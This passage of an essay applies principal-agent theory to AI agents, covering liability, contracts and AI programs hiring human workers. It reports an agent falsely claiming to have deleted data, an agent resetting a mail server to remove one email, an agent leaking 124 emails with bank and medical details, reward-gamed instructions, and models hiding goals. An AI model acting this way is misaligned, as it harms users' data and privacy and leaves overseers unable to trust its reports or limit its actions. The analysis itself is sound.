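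Cheong and colleagues think the analogy with human agents breaks down. The law assumes one principal and one agent, but a model's developer, the business that hosts it, the operator and the user all influence an AI agent's behaviour. An agent also has to know what it has done to be candid about it. Cheong and colleagues cite an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text of the current session.

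Punishment cannot deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Some scholars would therefore make providers liable for AI agents much as employers are liable for their staff. To decide whether an employer is liable, courts often ask whether the employee was pursuing personal aims. Cheong and colleagues object that this question makes little sense for software. They suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, so that a victim would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. They also suggest requiring the provider to prove its case where only the provider has the evidence.

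Riedl and Desai agree that software cannot face penalties, but there is disagreement about how useful the duties are without penalties. Liu's tests of negotiating agents used several of the duties as automatic checks, so the duties can at least serve as a standard for judging an agent's conduct. The invoice company can avoid some of the legal uncertainty with a contract that requires the operator to take responsibility for any breach of these duties by its agent.

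### Self-interest or faulty training

Economic theory fits AI delegation best when we treat the business providing the AI as the agent. The contracts that Saig and colleagues designed rely on this, since a provider tempted to substitute a cheaper model will stop if cheating becomes unprofitable. This reasoning does not depend on what the model wants, if anything. The online essay *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* adds that agents tend to keep more profit when tasks are complex, and that their private information also affects how much they keep. The extra $5 that the invoice company had to leave the operator on each disputed invoice is an example of such profit.

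Rauba and colleagues apply principal-agent theory to the model itself because they think it can acquire goals that conflict with the principal's. They recommend testing whether a model shares the principal's goals or only appears to.

Cheong and colleagues reply that many failures look like disloyalty or carelessness but have no motive behind them. In one case they cite, an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. In another, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. Neither agent gained anything. A bonus for discretion would probably not have helped the second agent, because AI agents have no reliable way to check who is giving them instructions.

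Malenfant's study contains a similar failure. An automatic method rewrote the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score in the game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped paying to find out which option was unsafe. The new instructions relied on the highest-value option always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. The method had optimised exactly what it measured, so the failure did not require any agent to be selfish.

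The invoice company therefore has to work out which kind of failure occurred. If the operator secretly ran a cheap model, a large enough penalty removes the reason to do it again. If the promised model misread a date format, a penalty does not change the model, but it gives the operator a reason to test date formats before the next job. Liability likewise makes a carmaker test its brakes more carefully, even though it never wanted to sell faulty ones. Neither penalties nor testing are reliable against a model that conceals a goal of its own. The company then needs limits that work even if the model does not cooperate, such as keeping it out of the payment system.

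### When an AI agent hires a person

On the marketplace RentAHuman, the worker is a person who needs income, while the principal may be a program. The principal states the task, the location and the proof it wants, then chooses a worker or lets an AI agent choose one. According to RentAHuman, the principal reviews the proof before releasing payment.

A program that hires someone to put up a shop sign cannot go and look at it, so it depends on the evidence the worker sends. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) recorded the requirements in 779 listings from May 2026, almost all of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required some action in the physical world, 37.1% a photo and 30.9% proof of the worker's identity. The advertised price does not reflect these requirements, although a worker may care more about keeping their identity private than about earning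 an extra $10.

Listings labelled as coming from an AI agent or bot seemed to require more. Of these, 75% required at least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare calls this a hypothesis, because the idea for the comparison came from the same data and the 72 agent-labelled listings appeared under only 20 names. Many of these listings were also for field research, which requires someone at the location. When field research is excluded, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

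The labels on listings are unreliable too. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that about a third of the listings in a February 2026 sample came through channels meant for software, yet all of these were labelled "human". People can also use those channels, so a worker cannot tell from the channel or the label whether a person or an AI agent is hiring. Some listings were for help with fraud or impersonation, and a worker who sees only one small task may not recognise its purpose.

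Workers also risk wasting their time. A reporter earned nothing in the two days described in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). More than half of YeckehZaare's listings were marked "cancelled", though this does not show that anyone had already done the work.

People may also treat a program less generously than they would a human employer. In a large online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative in two-player games when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. If this carries over from games to jobs, an AI principal may get less of the goodwill that normally fills the gaps in an incomplete contract. It would then have to write more detailed instructions and demand more proof, which makes the job less attractive to the worker. Naming the person or company behind the program could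 help both sides, because the worker would know who is responsible for paying and the principal would have a reputation to protect.
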